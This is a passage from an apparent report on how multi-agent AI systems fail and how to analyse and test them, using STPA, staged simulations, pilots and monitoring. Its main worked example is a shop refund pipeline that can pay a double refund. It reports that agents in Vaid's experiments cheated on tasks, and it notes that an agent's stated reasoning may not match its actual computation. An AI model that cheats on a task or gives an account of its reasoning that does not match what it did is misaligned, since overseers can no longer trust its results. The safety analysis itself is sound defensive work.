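| Coordinator with specialists | Low REL, moderate RES | 0.025 | 0.112 | Contradicted |
| Sequential pipeline | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | Partly upheld |
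| Forced consensus | Very low REL relative to the agreed value, very low RES | 0.026 | 0.094 | Upheld |

According to the study's abstract, three of the five predictions held, but its detailed results list two as upheld, two as partly upheld and one as contradicted. Even the second count is generous, because forced consensus had the worst calibration of all and the prediction for the sequential pipeline would fit almost any result. The overall scores ranged only from 0.153 to 0.181, and no difference between two structures was significant in a paired test (smallest p = 0.075). Forced agreement could plausibly make forecasts less informative, but this experiment is too small to establish that. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that separating forced consensus from the other structures would take roughly 400 to 500 questions.

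Failures are also difficult to predict during a run. Pitre and colleagues trained a program to warn of an error one round ahead, using only patterns in the agents' answers and stated confidence. For premature agreement, the program was right in 66% of discussions, while never giving a warning would have been right in 56%. For disagreements that the group failed to resolve, the program was right in 58%, compared with 55% for never giving a warning.

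The third meaning, that nobody can explain the failure afterwards, has the least support. Perrow claims, in a passage quoted by a *Book Review*, that interactions in such accidents are incomprehensible "for some critical period of time". That is a serious problem for an operator during an emergency, but investigators have more time, and at Moerdijk they reconstructed the sequence of events in detail.

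Agent failures can be easier to explain than industrial accidents because researchers can change one thing and run the agents again. In one of Vaid's experiments, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Further tests traced this cheating, which had looked like spontaneous group behavior, to the sentence about acceptance. An agent's own account is weaker evidence because its stated reasoning may not match the computation that produced the action, as the Gradient Institute warns.

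### Starting from the loss instead of the parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis based on the control view of safety. In the four steps Leveson describes, analysts identify the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, diagram who controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how those actions could happen.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* adapts the method to agents, with a calendar assistant as the example. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and emails a colleague about it, revealing the nature of the appointment, even though each tool worked as specified. To anticipate such cases, analysts identify what each affected person values, treat the opposite as a loss, and write rules that a program can enforce. In this example, the email tool must not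 receive private details about anyone other than the recipient.

The same steps reveal a failure that the shop's worksheet does not list:

1. **Loss and hazard.** The shop loses money if the total refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid.
2. **Control structure.** The agents request refunds, and the refund tool pays them. All of them rely on the payment history for feedback, and many runs use the same tools at once.
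3. **Unsafe action.** Paying a refund is unsafe if another refund on the same order is already under way.
4. **Scenario.** A customer reports a broken kettle by email and again in a chat. Two runs start, and each reads the payment history before the other has paid.

Both runs find no earlier refund, both checking agents approve $45.50, and the shop pays $91. The refund identifier does not prevent this because the orchestrator creates a separate one for each of the two complaints. The cap on total refunds also fails if the tool reads the history and then pays in a separate step, because both runs can read the history before either pays.

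This is an emergent interaction unless someone promised that the payment history would include refunds in progress. It occurs only when the runs overlap. The shop can prevent it by having the refund tool reserve the amount on the order, in a single step that no other run can interrupt, before paying.

The paper on tool use sorts such rules into four types, which the shop could fill in as follows:

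| Type of rule | Rule for refunds |
|---|---|
| Block | Any refund that would bring payments and reservations above the price |
| Require | A reservation before every payment |
| Allow without asking | A first refund of up to $100 |
| Ask a person | A second complaint about an order while the first is still open |

As with hooks, a program outside the agent should enforce these rules. The researchers tested their rules with Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyzer checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings under them. This guarantee applies to a model of the calendar assistant and covers only the hazards that the researchers wrote down. It also requires private data to be labeled correctly, and an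 outside tool might not supply correct labels.

An analyst using an interface worksheet could also have found the double refund by applying "stale state" to the payment history and considering two simultaneous runs. STPA makes an analyst more likely to consider simultaneous runs because the hazard concerns the customer's order rather than a single run.

There is little evidence on which method finds more failures. Leveson, who helped develop STPA, cites a fertilizer plant where it was compared with HAZOP, the method that guide words come from. An experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions before the plant opened but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A long worksheet can therefore miss an important interaction, but we can't tell from one plant how often that happens.

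### Simulation and staged testing

Running the parts together can reveal interactions that nobody thought to write down. The Gradient Institute recommends four stages: simple simulations, tests in an isolated but realistic copy of the system, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes the organization to more potential harm than the last, so the aim is to find problems early, while they are still easy to fix. In a simulation, the real agents work in an artificial environment, where testers can add agents, break tools or reword prompts. The shop could simulate pairs of complaints about the same order and vary the delay between them.

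The model calls are fairly cheap. The 500 forecasts by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cost $109.65, or about 22 cents each, and took just over three hours. At that price, the shop would spend about $6,600 on the 30,000 clean runs it would need to support its lowest occurrence rating. Building a simulation that resembles the real shop is harder. According to the Gradient Institute, a more detailed simulation can look more realistic in general but be harder to match to a particular workplace.

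Simulations can miss failures because they give agents fewer tools, tidier information or less time to adapt to one another than real work does. They can also miss failures that occur only on tasks they leave out. If Vaid had run the networks only on the second programming problem, there would have been no cheating among 3,055 agents. Treating those as independent runs would suggest a cheating rate of at most about 0.1%, but the rate on the other problem reached 30%. More runs of the second problem would not have corrected the estimate.

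To allow for such gaps, the Gradient Institute suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. If the simulation produced no failures, any multiple of the rate is still zero, so the shop should instead multiply the highest failure rate compatible with its results. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, so a safety factor of three, which the shop would have to choose by judgment, would give 3%.

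A pilot uses real customers, but its extra human oversight and small size can hide coordination problems that will appear later. If the shop sends a random 1% of complaints to the new pipeline, only one pair of complaints in 10,000 will go there together, so the double refund would almost never occur. Assigning customers rather than complaints to the pilot would raise this to one pair in 100. Testers should therefore also create overlapping complaints on purpose.

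After full deployment, the shop can compare each order's total refunds with its price. This check would reveal a double refund whether it came from a collision, a retry or a cause nobody had considered. It detects the loss only after the payment, so the reservation is still necessary.

Monitoring also has to continue when nobody has changed the pipeline. Leveson (2004) observes in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that systems often drift into a high-risk state through a series of small adaptations, without anyone deciding to accept more risk. For example, if the shop starts answering complaints on social media, more customers may report the same problem twice. The shop would see that risk growing before it lost any money if it tracked the share of orders with two open complaints.
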